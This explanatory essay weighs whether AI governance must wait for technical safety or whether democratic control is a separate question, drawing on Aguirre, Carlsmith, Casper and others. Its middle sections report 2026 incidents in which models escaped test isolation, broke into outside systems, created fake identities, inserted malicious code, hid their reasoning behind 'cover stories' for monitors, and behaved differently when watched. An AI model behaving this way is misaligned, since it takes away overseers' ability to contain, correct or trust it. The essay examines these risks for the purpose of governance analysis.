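# Does AI governance depend on solving technical safety first, or is democratic control a separate question?

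## What does it mean for AI governance to depend on technical safety?

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, company rules and agreements that determine what AI developers build and how people use AI. People who work on the subject disagree about how much it depends on engineering. Some think governance is secondary until engineers can make powerful systems do what anyone wants. Others think that who makes decisions about AI, and who is accountable for them, is a political question that engineering cannot settle and that must be addressed now.

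The Statement on Superintelligence addresses both technical safety and democratic control. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched it on 22 October 2025 and has since counted 134,015 signatures. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in".

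Either condition could hold without the other. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a beginner's guide, cites nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, which many people kept opposing for decades despite a scientific consensus that they were safe. A product could also be popular even though most experts consider it dangerous.

Signatories lean on the two conditions differently. In the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the Statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which leaves the public out. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that nobody building these systems has asked humanity "if this is OK". Yoshua Bengio, the most cited AI scientist, wants both: a scientific way to design systems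 that cannot harm people, and a much stronger public say. The institute also released a US poll, and its headline figure mixes the conditions up a little. In it, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That is public support for the *scientific* condition, and it reveals little about what the same people would want once the scientists were satisfied. (Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, turned this into 95% of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence, which does not follow, since some of the 95% may simply have been unsure.)

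Governments have so far taken up the safety condition more than the public one. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders and ministers, including the prime ministers of Canada, Australia and Singapore, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also want UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, which means checking that a developer or state keeps to an agreed limit, by means a rival can trust. They write that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control", but they don't specify which humans or make public support a condition. The Élysée, the French presidency, published its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that November. Its areas of consensus are similar: a predictable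 regulatory framework, quick results on matters such as incident reporting and verification, and rigorous evaluation standards.

### The basic terms

*Technical safety* is engineering work meant to make AI systems behave as intended and keep them correctable. One example is testing whether a software agent stops when its operator tells it to. *Technical alignment* is the part of this work concerned with getting a system to pursue the goals or rules that people gave it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a failure in the computer game CoastRunners. The agent's makers wanted it to race and used the score as a stand-in for that, but it learned to maximise its score by looping in circles and never finished the race.

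The *normative problem* is the question of which goals or rules people should give an AI system, and by what right. For example, someone must decide whether a chatbot with users in a hundred countries should follow a single rule on blasphemy, and it must be settled who may make that decision. Gabriel argues that no technical method avoids this problem. Engineers might let a system learn values from a moral expert, or from records of how large numbers of people behave, but somebody still has to choose the expert or decide whose behaviour to include. People can also be mistaken about what they ought to do, so a perfect copy of their choices would not settle what is right.

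Writers draw the line between technical and normative problems in different places. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) follows Gabriel in taking the aim to be alignment with *values*, so its notion of alignment includes the normative problem. The essay *Alignment is not enough* uses "alignment" to mean getting an AI to do what we want without it trying to do things that basically nobody would want, and calls this notion "value-free". One reader replied that engineers could hardly build such a system without some account of which things nobody would want. That objection seems right about the second part of the essay's definition. Technical alignment in the narrower sense avoids it, because it covers only whether a system pursues the goals people gave it, good or bad.

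AI governance, as defined at the start, includes more than government action. A law that requires outside testing before a company releases a model is governance, and so is the company's own rule about who may approve the release. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) also counts norms and habits that develop in the rest of society.

*Legitimacy* is what gives those who hold power a right to use it, beyond their ability to do so. A junta and an elected government may be equally able to collect taxes, but the elected government has a much better claim to them. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in a weaker sense, for general acceptance that a decision process was "fair and well-considered". A process can be legitimate in this weaker sense but not the first, for instance when people accept it because someone has misled them about how it works.

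### Necessity, order and priority

The claim that governance depends on technical safety can mean at least three things:

- **Necessity:** governance cannot succeed without technical safety.
- **Order:** governance must come later than technical safety.
- **Priority:** governance deserves less effort now than technical safety does.

These claims are easy to confuse, partly because "safety comes first" can mean any of them, but none implies another, as a simple example from aviation shows.

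Something can be necessary for a law to succeed without having to come before the law or being the best use of additional money. An air law can't give passengers safe flights if nobody knows how to build a wing that reliably stays on, so the law needs sound engineering to succeed. Parliament can still ban aircraft from carrying passengers without a safety certificate, and it should do so before airlines sell the first ticket. If ten thousand engineers already work on wings and nobody works on liability for crashes, the government should probably fund a lawyer before another engineer.

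Suppose a town puts off its rules on airport noise until it knows which engines the airlines will use. The delay may be sensible even though noise rules work just as well on unsafe planes, so one task can come first without being necessary for the next. Coming second doesn't make the rules a low priority either. If they will take five years to draft and the engines arrive in five years, the drafting has to start today. Priority can also depend on cost-effectiveness alone. If a pound spent on wings saves more lives this year than a pound spent on air law, the wings should get the pound, even if the law would do some good by itself and there is no reason to postpone it.

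Whether the necessity claim holds for AI depends on what governance is supposed to achieve. Directing a superintelligence towards public ends requires that somebody can direct it, but people can be stopped from building one without that ability. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, and adds that avoidance has to last, because the world will either handle the problem or fail unless someone prevents superintelligent agents from ever being built. The Statement's ban is a way of avoiding the problem. It puts prohibition first, then technical safety, then development, so it doesn't support the view that rules should wait for technical safety.

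Another question is how fully AI must be controlled before it can be governed. Dafoe compares controlling AI with the much older problem of controlling corporations, armies and political parties. That problem is also unsolved, since the existing remedies are patchwork and sometimes fail catastrophically. Societies govern anyway, which suggests that imperfect control need not make governance pointless. It is much less clear whether the comparison holds for a system far more capable than its overseers, and Dafoe expects the two control problems to make each other worse.

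The order claim resembles what Gabriel calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve technical alignment in a way that lets people "load" whatever values they like later. Some adherents infer that the philosophical questions can wait, but Gabriel doubts this. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism. It is less obvious how such a system would respect rights, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do in total. So the methods engineers choose now may limit which values people can load later. Gabriel offers this only as a possibility, and wrote before developers routinely steered language models with written instructions. Developers can include rights in those instructions, but that leaves open who writes them and how reliably a system will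 follow them.

Disputes about priority are mostly about money and attention. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes one such dispute between two stereotyped camps. People who work on bias and inequality worry that spending on extinction risk takes resources from work on harms that are already happening. People who fear uncontrollable AI reply that working only on present harms may be futile if AI causes a catastrophe. People also disagree about whether a funding imbalance exists.

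People who worry about AI safety may still favor governance over technical work. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* urges effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to move effort from technical work to advocacy and regulation. It argues that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, and that a few companies hold the most advanced models, so outsiders can do less to help. Unlike the first reason, the second applies only to people outside those companies.

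### Which kind of "democratising"

"Democratic" needs as much care as "depends on". AI companies often promise to democratise AI, and Seger and colleagues separate four things the promise can mean:

- **Use:** making AI easy for many people to use, as in Microsoft's plan to put it into every application.
- **Development:** helping more people build and modify AI systems. Stability AI did this when it let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion.
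- **Profits:** spreading the money that AI earns, through taxes for example, or through a "windfall clause", by which a company binds itself to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they ever exceed something like 1% of world output.
- **Governance:** spreading influence over whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

This dispute is about who governs AI. *Democratic control* of AI means that the people it affects make the decisions about it, or can hold the decision-makers to account, as political equals. A company could give its model away and share its profits but still make every important decision alone. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended open release by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues point out that this was an argument for dispersing control, and that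 it left open who should make a decision as high-stakes as open release. Release can also be very hard to reverse. Meta restricted its language model LLaMA to researchers and others it approved case by case, but a week later the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) leaked to the public.

The four aims can conflict. An AI tool for discovering drugs is useful mainly to a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers, and others could repurpose it to find new toxins. If the public chose to restrict the tool, governance would become more democratic but use would become less so. Seger and colleagues give governance precedence in such cases because they think the other three aims are valuable only as far as they match the interests and values of the people affected. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?*, Seger (2024) applies this ranking to open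 release, which can itself conflict with democratic governance. Some people will reject the ranking in particular cases. For example, anyone who believes that justice requires AI companies to share profits with displaced workers will not think a vote could remove that obligation.

### The two views

The *safety-first view* holds that governance can achieve little of lasting value unless engineers solve technical safety. Yudkowsky and Soares make the starkest case for it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own that conflict with ours and that a superintelligence would easily win the conflict. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the default outcome "is that we lose control of it". It would then hardly matter whether a parliament, a general or a company had ordered the system,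 because none of them would be in charge afterwards. Aguirre likewise argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it. A person can hold the view without expecting extinction, since a rule about how a system must behave does little if its developer cannot make it behave that way. The view also leaves room for a ban to buy time. Its premises are contested. A review in Lawfare lists as open questions how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

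The *separate-question view* holds that technical success would not settle the problem of democratic control of AI. *Alignment is not enough* considers an AI of world-altering power controlled by a body that, on reflection, people should not have given control to. If the US government had such a system, the rest of humanity could probably not take back control, and the essay calls it unjust to subject everyone to such an arbitrary decision. This objection applies even if the system works properly. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reaches a similar position by focusing on danger rather than justice. He argues that the basic threat is the power that superintelligence confers, whether or not any system goes rogue, and that much alignment work brings that power closer. Others with related views include Casper, who in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* treats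 safety as an ongoing struggle with no final technical solution, and advocates of plurality, a programme associated with Audrey Tang for steering AI through many communities and tools for cooperation across differences. The separate-question view is hard to defend when nobody controls the system, since even a perfectly fair vote on what it should do would change nothing.

Many people hold parts of both views. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) answered the leaders' call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. Brakel wants binding oversight of AI companies now, and wants the companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, until researchers have made it safe. Meanwhile, Brakel wants states to invest in hardware that could verify an international deal. On this view, safety research has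 to come before one dangerous kind of development, but binding oversight should begin before that research is finished.

The two camps in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* don't exactly match the two views here, but the piece's analysis of their disagreement applies fairly well. Both camps distrust technology companies and worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability. They differ mainly in how likely they think AI that nobody can control is. In 2023 one side expected such systems eventually, and the other thought the chance was negligible for the foreseeable future. The second position is harder to defend now, because the call that Finland's president published in 2026 refers to AI systems that recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Those incidents were failures of control, though they fall well short of a system that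 nobody can stop.

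## Can anyone govern an AI system that its makers cannot control?

The safety-first view gets most of its force from a simple thought: people can't direct a machine that won't take direction. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A law or a vote steers an AI system only if someone can make the system comply.
2. Nobody can reliably make a superintelligence comply.
3. So nobody can count on a law or a vote to steer a superintelligence.
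4. So a public vote on what a superintelligence should do would be empty, however fair the vote was.

A country could hold a fair, high-turnout referendum on whether its new superintelligence should spend its first year on cancer research or fusion power. If voters chose cancer research by ten points but the system pursued a project of its own, the vote would decide nothing, because nobody could enforce the result.

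If the argument is right, it also matters little who builds the system. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, with no exception for democracies or careful companies. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that racing to own a superintelligence is a mistake because no human institution could reliably control one. Even the hopeful case depends on control. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superintelligence could bring abundance if people could build it and steer it in the right way.

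The first premise is compatible with the fact that laws about machines usually bind people, because people can obey such laws only if they can control the machines. A speed limit applies to the driver, but it works only because the car has brakes. Likewise, a law that orders a company to keep its AI within certain bounds works only if the company is able to do so. The premise also has to account for a superintelligence that might respect the result of a vote because it cared about democracy, even though nobody could have forced it to. If engineers gave it that concern on purpose, they succeeded at technical alignment, which is consistent with the safety-first view. If they didn't, the public was lucky but not in control. The premise therefore holds as long as "make the system comply" includes building it so that it complies.

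### Aguirre's case against control

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Aguirre defends it at length in the essay *Control Inversion* (2025). He counts people as having meaningful control of an AI system only if they can do five things:

- understand what the system is doing and why
- change its goals
- set limits on its behaviour that it keeps to
- overrule its individual decisions
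- shut it down in an emergency

An ordinary chess program is more or less controllable. Few players understand all of its moves, but anyone can close the program. Aguirre gives three arguments that a superintelligence would not be controllable.

Aguirre first argues that control is adversarial. Overseers need limits, overrides and off switches most when a system is about to do something they don't want. A system with goals has a reason to resist these controls, because it will usually achieve less of its original goal if someone changes that goal or switches the system off. The overseers then compete with a system that thinks faster and plans better than they do, and he expects them to lose regardless of the constraints they started with.

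Whether anyone can govern an AI system that its makers cannot control depends on how single-mindedly it pursues its goals. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Joe Carlsmith does not assume that a superintelligence would be uncontainable by default. He thinks that limiting a system's options will probably help, as will building in rules such as "don't lie" that hold whatever its other goals. He also thinks people shouldn't give up on systems that accept correction. Aguirre's contest therefore takes place only if engineers fail to build a system that accepts correction, though Carlsmith's views don't prove that such a system is possible.

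The second argument applies even to a perfectly aligned system. Aguirre argues that humans and a superintelligence would differ so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought that control would be either impossible or meaningless. If a system thinks fifty times as fast as its overseer, it does more than a month's worth of human thinking in the sixteen hours she is away from work. When she returns, she probably reads a summary that the system wrote. She can still reject its decisions, but she has little basis for judging them. This should especially worry anyone who wants democratic control, because a parliament acts much more slowly than a single overseer. One remedy is to make the system wait for its overseers, but that gives up much of the speed that made it useful. Another is to have other AI systems check it, but then people need a reason to trust those systems.

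The third argument is that the conditions in which companies build AI make it less likely that anyone will put strong controls in place and keep them there. Competitors race, businesses save money by handing decisions to machines, and systems may spread by themselves. OpenAI, for example, estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which a rival could save by skipping the monitoring.

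This last argument fits awkwardly into a case for the safety-first view. It supports the premise that nobody can control a superintelligence, but only if institutions stay roughly as they are. If a government made every company pay for monitoring, the argument would lose some of its force. Anyone who relies on it therefore accepts that control depends partly on governance. Aguirre would not object, since his complaint that nobody has asked humanity is also about governance.

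Older versions of the impossibility claim set a higher standard for control. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that less intelligent agents can't *permanently* control more intelligent ones, and that nobody can show a non-deterministic system to be always 100% safe. Both claims could be true without settling much, since nobody can show that a bridge is 100% safe either, and people still govern bridges. The paper's better point is that some paths of AI development have no "undo" button. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse, but after a superintelligence has taken over, there may be nobody able to learn from the failure. That is a reason to demand far more reliability than usual, though not perfection.

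### How controllable are the models of late 2026?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence on the second premise is indirect. It is still relevant because people can lose control in part and by degrees, and several partial losses occurred in 2026. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that such losses can occur far below superintelligence, and they complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely define control.

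The most serious known case happened at OpenAI in July. During an internal cybersecurity test, models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of AI agents got out and hundreds joined the attack. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

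On 20 September it happened again, on a much smaller scale. An agent was working on a search task, and its developers believed it had access only to an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had written a safety case for this training, a structured argument, based on evidence, that the risk was acceptable. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, which it did here. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

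According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the monitoring system noticed the model's escape within fifteen minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job then took two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI has since built a central system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop.

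Judged against Aguirre's list, OpenAI failed to enforce limits in July and again in September, after a round of improvements. Its emergency shutdown was poor and is now much better. How bad this mixed record looks depends on what one expected. Somebody who thinks of AI safety as ordinary security engineering will see a vulnerability that staff found and fixed in under two weeks. But the company had just spent a great deal of effort fixing vulnerabilities, and an agent that was only trying to look something up found another.

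It is also unclear how much the monitoring catches. Transluce AI, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered questions about it when Kahn wrote. Outside testers have also found gaps in the company's monitoring of its own agents.

Other developers have had similar trouble. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), which adds that Anthropic and Meta have reported escapes of their own. The count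 doesn't give a failure rate, so it can't be used to rank the companies, but it does show that the problem isn't limited to one of them.

The evidence on whether people can understand these systems and change their goals is less public and more worrying. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models as difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Developers have long relied on monitors that read a model's step-by-step reasoning to catch bad plans. According to these sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the monitor.

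They also said that models show signs of detecting when people are watching. This affects how to interpret nearly all the other evidence. A model that recognises a test may pass it without being safe elsewhere, so better scores could mean either that the model behaves better or that it detects tests more often.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees probably talk to journalists more than contented ones do. But the companies and their researchers say similar things openly. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that nobody in the field can yet align such systems reliably, though researchers do have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." OpenAI holds that nobody can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm while a model is in training, as 日本時事新聞 reports from the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. At that stage, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring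 instead.

So developers know that they have only partial control of their current models. The second premise also assumes that control gets harder as systems become more capable. That seems likely, but it is an extrapolation, and engineers do learn from failures. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI doubts that it can make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability. The lessons from one model may therefore carry over only partly to the next, and regulators may learn rather little about a new model from evidence that an earlier one was safe.

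### Might present methods be enough?

Some people close to the work think the problem is manageable. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was pausing at the time, but it expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that safeguards improve as fast as the systems they guard. This could work, and it is hard to see what else could keep up, but it assumes that the defending models are themselves trustworthy, which is in doubt. The September escape also suggests that OpenAI's August improvements were not enough, though it is not direct evidence about Anthropic's safeguards.

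A more philosophical reply disputes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED). *The IABIED statement is not literally true* argues that techniques similar to current ones will probably be good enough for some capable AIs, and that a safe route to superintelligence is at least possible. It does not claim that people are likely to take that route. One reader found this pedantic, and compared it to answering a warning that over a billion people would die if a major nuclear power launched most of its weapons by saying that the missiles could all be aimed at the ocean.

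If nobody can ever control a superintelligence, waiting for technical safety is pointless and any ban should be permanent, but if nobody can reliably control one yet, delay has some value. The impossibility arguments are meant to establish the first claim but don't, while the evidence from 2026 supports the second quite well.

Carlsmith adds a reason why the weaker premise might eventually stop being true. Engineers need one system that is safe and helpful enough to assist with the next, even if they don't know today how to control the most powerful AI possible. AIs somewhat short of superintelligence might already be capable enough to help in this way. If those systems can't work out how to go further safely, they can tell people so. The plan depends heavily on the first system being safe, because people shouldn't trust safety advice from a system that gives its monitors false explanations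 for its actions.

Staff inside the companies also disagree. Some of Mills's sources think the problem can be fixed, while others want their employers to stop training new models. Since the people best placed to know are this divided, nobody should assume in an argument that control is certain to fail or certain to succeed. But the safety-first argument needs only the weaker premise, at least for any superintelligence that a company builds before the problem is solved.

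### Deciding not to build

If nobody can yet control a superintelligence, a vote on what it should do would have no effect. Governance can still be effective if it includes deciding which systems get built. Governments can't recall a virus once it has spread, but they can decide which laboratories may keep samples. Similarly, a decision not to build a superintelligence would apply to engineers, executives and chip suppliers, people whose conduct the law already regulates.

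Carlsmith's vocabulary is useful here. He says that people fail on the alignment problem if there is a *loss of control*, by which he means that AIs seek power in ways that no user or designer intended, until they dominate the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. There are three ways not to fail:

| Outcome | Do people build superintelligent agents? | Can people safely get the main benefits out of those agents? |
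|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | There are no such agents |
| Handling the problem | Yes | No, only limited or tightly restricted uses |
| Solving the problem | Yes | Yes |

Carlsmith points out that humanity is currently avoiding the alignment problem, though perhaps not for much longer. Choosing to keep avoiding it, by not building superintelligence, would be an act of governance that doesn't require solving alignment. Officials would still need technical ways to tell which projects are heading for superintelligence, and rivals would want to verify each other's compliance. Measuring what a system can do is hard, but it is a different task from making the system obey.

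A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure diseases and end poverty, so avoiding it could mean losing those benefits. Carlsmith calls it a "costly non-failure" when people stay safe but miss the main benefits, and he would accept one if necessary. He also thinks people might lose less than it seems, because some of the same benefits could come from AI that doesn't act as an agent, systems that are superhuman in only a few fields, or fast systems only slightly better than human experts.

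The people most convinced that superintelligence is uncontrollable seem to agree that this kind of governance could work. The leaders of MIRI's research put the chance of human extinction above 90% *if there is no aggressive policy response soon*. People quoting the number can easily leave out that condition, but the institute's recommendation that governments halt development depends on it. Yudkowsky's pessimism has also long been partly about politics and how hard people will try, not only about the technology. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls the 2022 April Fool's post in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard".

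Weak technical control damages governance most when it comes to handling the problem. Carlsmith's examples of handling are using superintelligent agents only for something like mathematical research, or only in very restrictive environments. Developers already do something similar with weaker models. OpenAI set ten thousand agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, while the model was still in the research stage. A law could allow superintelligent AI to prove theorems in a sealed facility and forbid everything else. But it would work only if the seal held, and both of OpenAI's escapes began in sealed research environments. Anthropic gave Mills much the same warning about proposals to keep the strongest models inside the companies: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

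Governance can still affect how bad a failure of containment would be. In a loss-of-control scenario, AIs seize some of their power and get the rest from people who handed it over earlier. Carlsmith treats the mix as a spectrum, from a system that breaks out of a locked laboratory with only its abilities to AIs that already run the companies, the courts and the army when they stop following instructions. A legislature can't do much about what a system is able to seize, but it can refuse to give AI command of the police. Such a rule helps even if nobody ever learns how to make a superintelligence obey, though it might not help enough against a sufficiently capable system.

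Solving alignment does not remove the need for governance either. By Carlsmith's definition, one developer could solve alignment while another developer's rogue system was already loose, or while more reckless competitors held most of the power. If governance starts only after the first developer succeeds, that success may not protect anyone in the meantime.

The argument from uncontrollability is right only on a narrow point. People can't direct a superintelligence to public ends unless somebody can make it follow directions, and nobody has yet shown that they can. Until someone does, a politician who promises superintelligence under democratic control is promising something no engineer knows how to deliver.

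On the question of order, though, the argument supports putting democratic control first, which is the opposite of how people often use it. If a vote counts for nothing once an uncontrollable system is running, the public has to have its say before anyone builds the system. The referendum on cancer and fusion came too late. A referendum two years earlier, on whether to build the system at all, could have been decisive, provided that the government could stop its own companies, but it would not have stopped the neighboring country.

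## If AI were reliably controlled, would it still matter who controls it?

Suppose engineers learn to make very capable AI do what its operators tell it. Voters who want their country's superintelligence to work on cancer could get their way only if the operators pass on the request. A company that preferred fusion could have the system work on that instead.

Stephen Casper argued in March 2025 that technical alignment can be sufficient for safety only if systemic effects cause no catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. Systemic effects are harms that many people and machines produce together without anyone choosing them. He considers both conditions highly uncertain.

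Financial markets have already had systemic accidents. Nielsen mentions the Flash Crash of 2010, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Trading algorithms contributed to the crash, but it didn't require any program to act against its owner's instructions. Slower effects could be worse, including what David Duvenaud and others call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their work.

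Whether everyone in control of AI is benevolent depends partly on how many people are in control. Casper thinks that if humanity survives highly transformative AI, either one coalition will monopolise the technology or it will spread. He expects it to spread, as earlier transformative technologies did. In that case, he thinks it is "almost inevitable" that some developers will be malicious or reckless. Even if each of twenty developers has a 95% chance of behaving responsibly, and the chances are independent, the probability that all twenty do so is only about 36%. One bad developer might not be enough for a catastrophe, however, since the other nineteen could defend against it.

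### The nuclear comparison

Casper's main example is nuclear technology. He calls the "nuclear alignment" problem virtually solved, because reactors make energy and bombs destroy cities when their users want them to. People still live in danger of nuclear war, which he attributes to institutions.

This example shows well how control over a device can leave open what people do with it, but it is a weaker guide to where effort should go, because it assumes the engineers have already made the device reliable. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. If bombs had routinely gone off in such accidents, arms treaties would have been much less useful. Casper agrees that it is very nice to live in a world where nuclear plants rarely fail catastrophically. AI hasn't reached that stage, judging by OpenAI's two escapes in 2026.

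A bomb also has no goals, and one reader complained that Casper leaves out the danger that alignment research began with, an AI with a mind and aims of its own. But that reader didn't want better control ("Slavery's problem wasn't a lack of better chains") and preferred to think of alignment as midwifery, bringing compatible minds into being.

Casper uses the nuclear case again to argue that one group is unlikely to take over the world. Nuclear weapons could have allowed a form of global control in the 1940s, yet no nation managed to dominate. That is some evidence, but it's a single case, and a bomb is a poor tool for ruling people. Obedient AI might be able to police a city and collect its taxes, which a bomb can't do.

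### Do safety researchers think alignment is enough?

The first reply under Casper's post came from Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment. He said that people in his field don't generally believe that solving it would be sufficient. Practically every alignment researcher he could think of also talked about governance and competitive races, and he asked whom Casper had in mind. (He offered Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a possible example.)

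Casper answered that he cared more about what people do than what they say. He said large parts of the AI safety community *act* as if alignment were enough, including most people who work on supervising very capable systems, understanding the inner workings of models, and deception. Byrnes replied that MIRI had left technical alignment for governance, and guessed that the careers advice group 80,000 Hours was steering people into the two fields about equally. He also thought the argument was circular, because Casper had picked out people who do technical work and then used that work as evidence of what they believe.

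Byrnes seems to be right about this. A person's job is weak evidence about what they think the world needs most. For example, another commenter worked on technical safety because it was their comparative advantage, but broadly agreed with Casper and gave almost all their donations to governance.

The more important disagreement was over whether safety requires getting better at technical alignment. Byrnes argued that without a solution to alignment, more and more people will get hold of a profitable recipe for making powerful AIs that don't care whether humans live or die. Casper thought it more likely than not that we're "already sufficiently good at" alignment, reasoning that any catastrophe would probably come from people who weren't following the best safety practices of their time.

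Byrnes agreed with that prediction but not with what Casper drew from it. To avoid extinction, he said, people must do one of two things:

- never build superintelligence
- find safety practices that are good enough *and* get the relevant people to follow them

Byrnes thinks each part is very hard. People might ignore good practices, but that is no reason to stop inventing them. Some laboratories study potential pandemic viruses under weak precautions, but this doesn't mean the engineers who developed strict ones wasted their time. Byrnes wants some people to make strict precautions cheap and easy to use, others to press laboratories to adopt them, and others to argue against doing the riskiest research at all.

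Casper then said that he wasn't against alignment solutions. He was addressing the frontier companies and their allies, who he thinks focus on alignment more than its usefulness justifies. He repeated that progress on alignment brings powerful AI sooner and makes misuse more dangerous.

His claim that alignment is already good enough looks weak now, because OpenAI's September escape happened after a round of improvements. Even if reckless people cause most disasters, we can't conclude that careful people would have been safe, because there may be far more reckless people than careful ones. The exchange doesn't refute his milder claim that companies put too much of their effort into alignment compared with everything else.

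### Would smarter systems solve the political problem?

Another commenter thought it made little sense to call the institutional challenge never-ending, because it would last a few decades at most. If people manage to control or align powerful AI, the commenter argued, the prospects for global coordination and for building institutions will change completely, and if they fail, people will no longer have a role. The commenter regarded most coordination problems as "things you can solve by being smarter", and thought this could be done honestly and with less harm than past methods caused.

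Casper replied that their disagreement depended on whether AI will become so powerful that normal human institutions inevitably lose control, or ought to, and a small regime takes over. He thought this unlikely and warned that people can easily use such a view to justify harmful actions. The commenter said this missed the point, since the argument didn't require a small regime or treat a loss of human control as desirable. Casper apologised for implying that it treated such a loss as desirable. The commenter then accepted that something like institutional challenges would remain, but expected much smarter systems to make most present ones obsolete within decades.

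Greater intelligence would surely help with some of these problems. If two states want a treaty but can't check each other's compliance, their AI systems might find a better inspection method. But other problems are conflicts of interest, such as two countries claiming the same island. In those cases, giving each side an obedient superintelligence may just help it fight harder.

Even when cooperation would make people better off overall, somebody usually has to give something up. Poleg's example in *intelligence is not the bottleneck* is traffic. A central system could improve traffic across a city by sending some passengers on longer routes and delaying others, but those people would have to accept it. He writes that we lack agreement on "who gets to decide, who has to sacrifice". A very capable system might persuade everyone to agree, and then it would matter a great deal who had told it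 what to argue for.

### Obedient AI in the hands of a company

In *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) imagines the world one year before the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that outperforms all humans in most cognitive tasks. In his scenario, AI systems are already highly capable but don't yet act by themselves, so somebody must be in charge of them, say Corporation X. If Corporation X wants to destroy democracy, it can, so the threat that people associate with AGI would already exist before AGI is invented.

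Acemoglu supposes that democracy stops working properly once inequality passes some threshold. Corporation X could push inequality past that threshold just by trying to enrich its shareholders, even if its AI does exactly what its owners ask. Acemoglu rejects the idea that Corporation X and a rival Corporation Y with its own obedient AI would restrain each other, and thinks competition could make them more ruthless.

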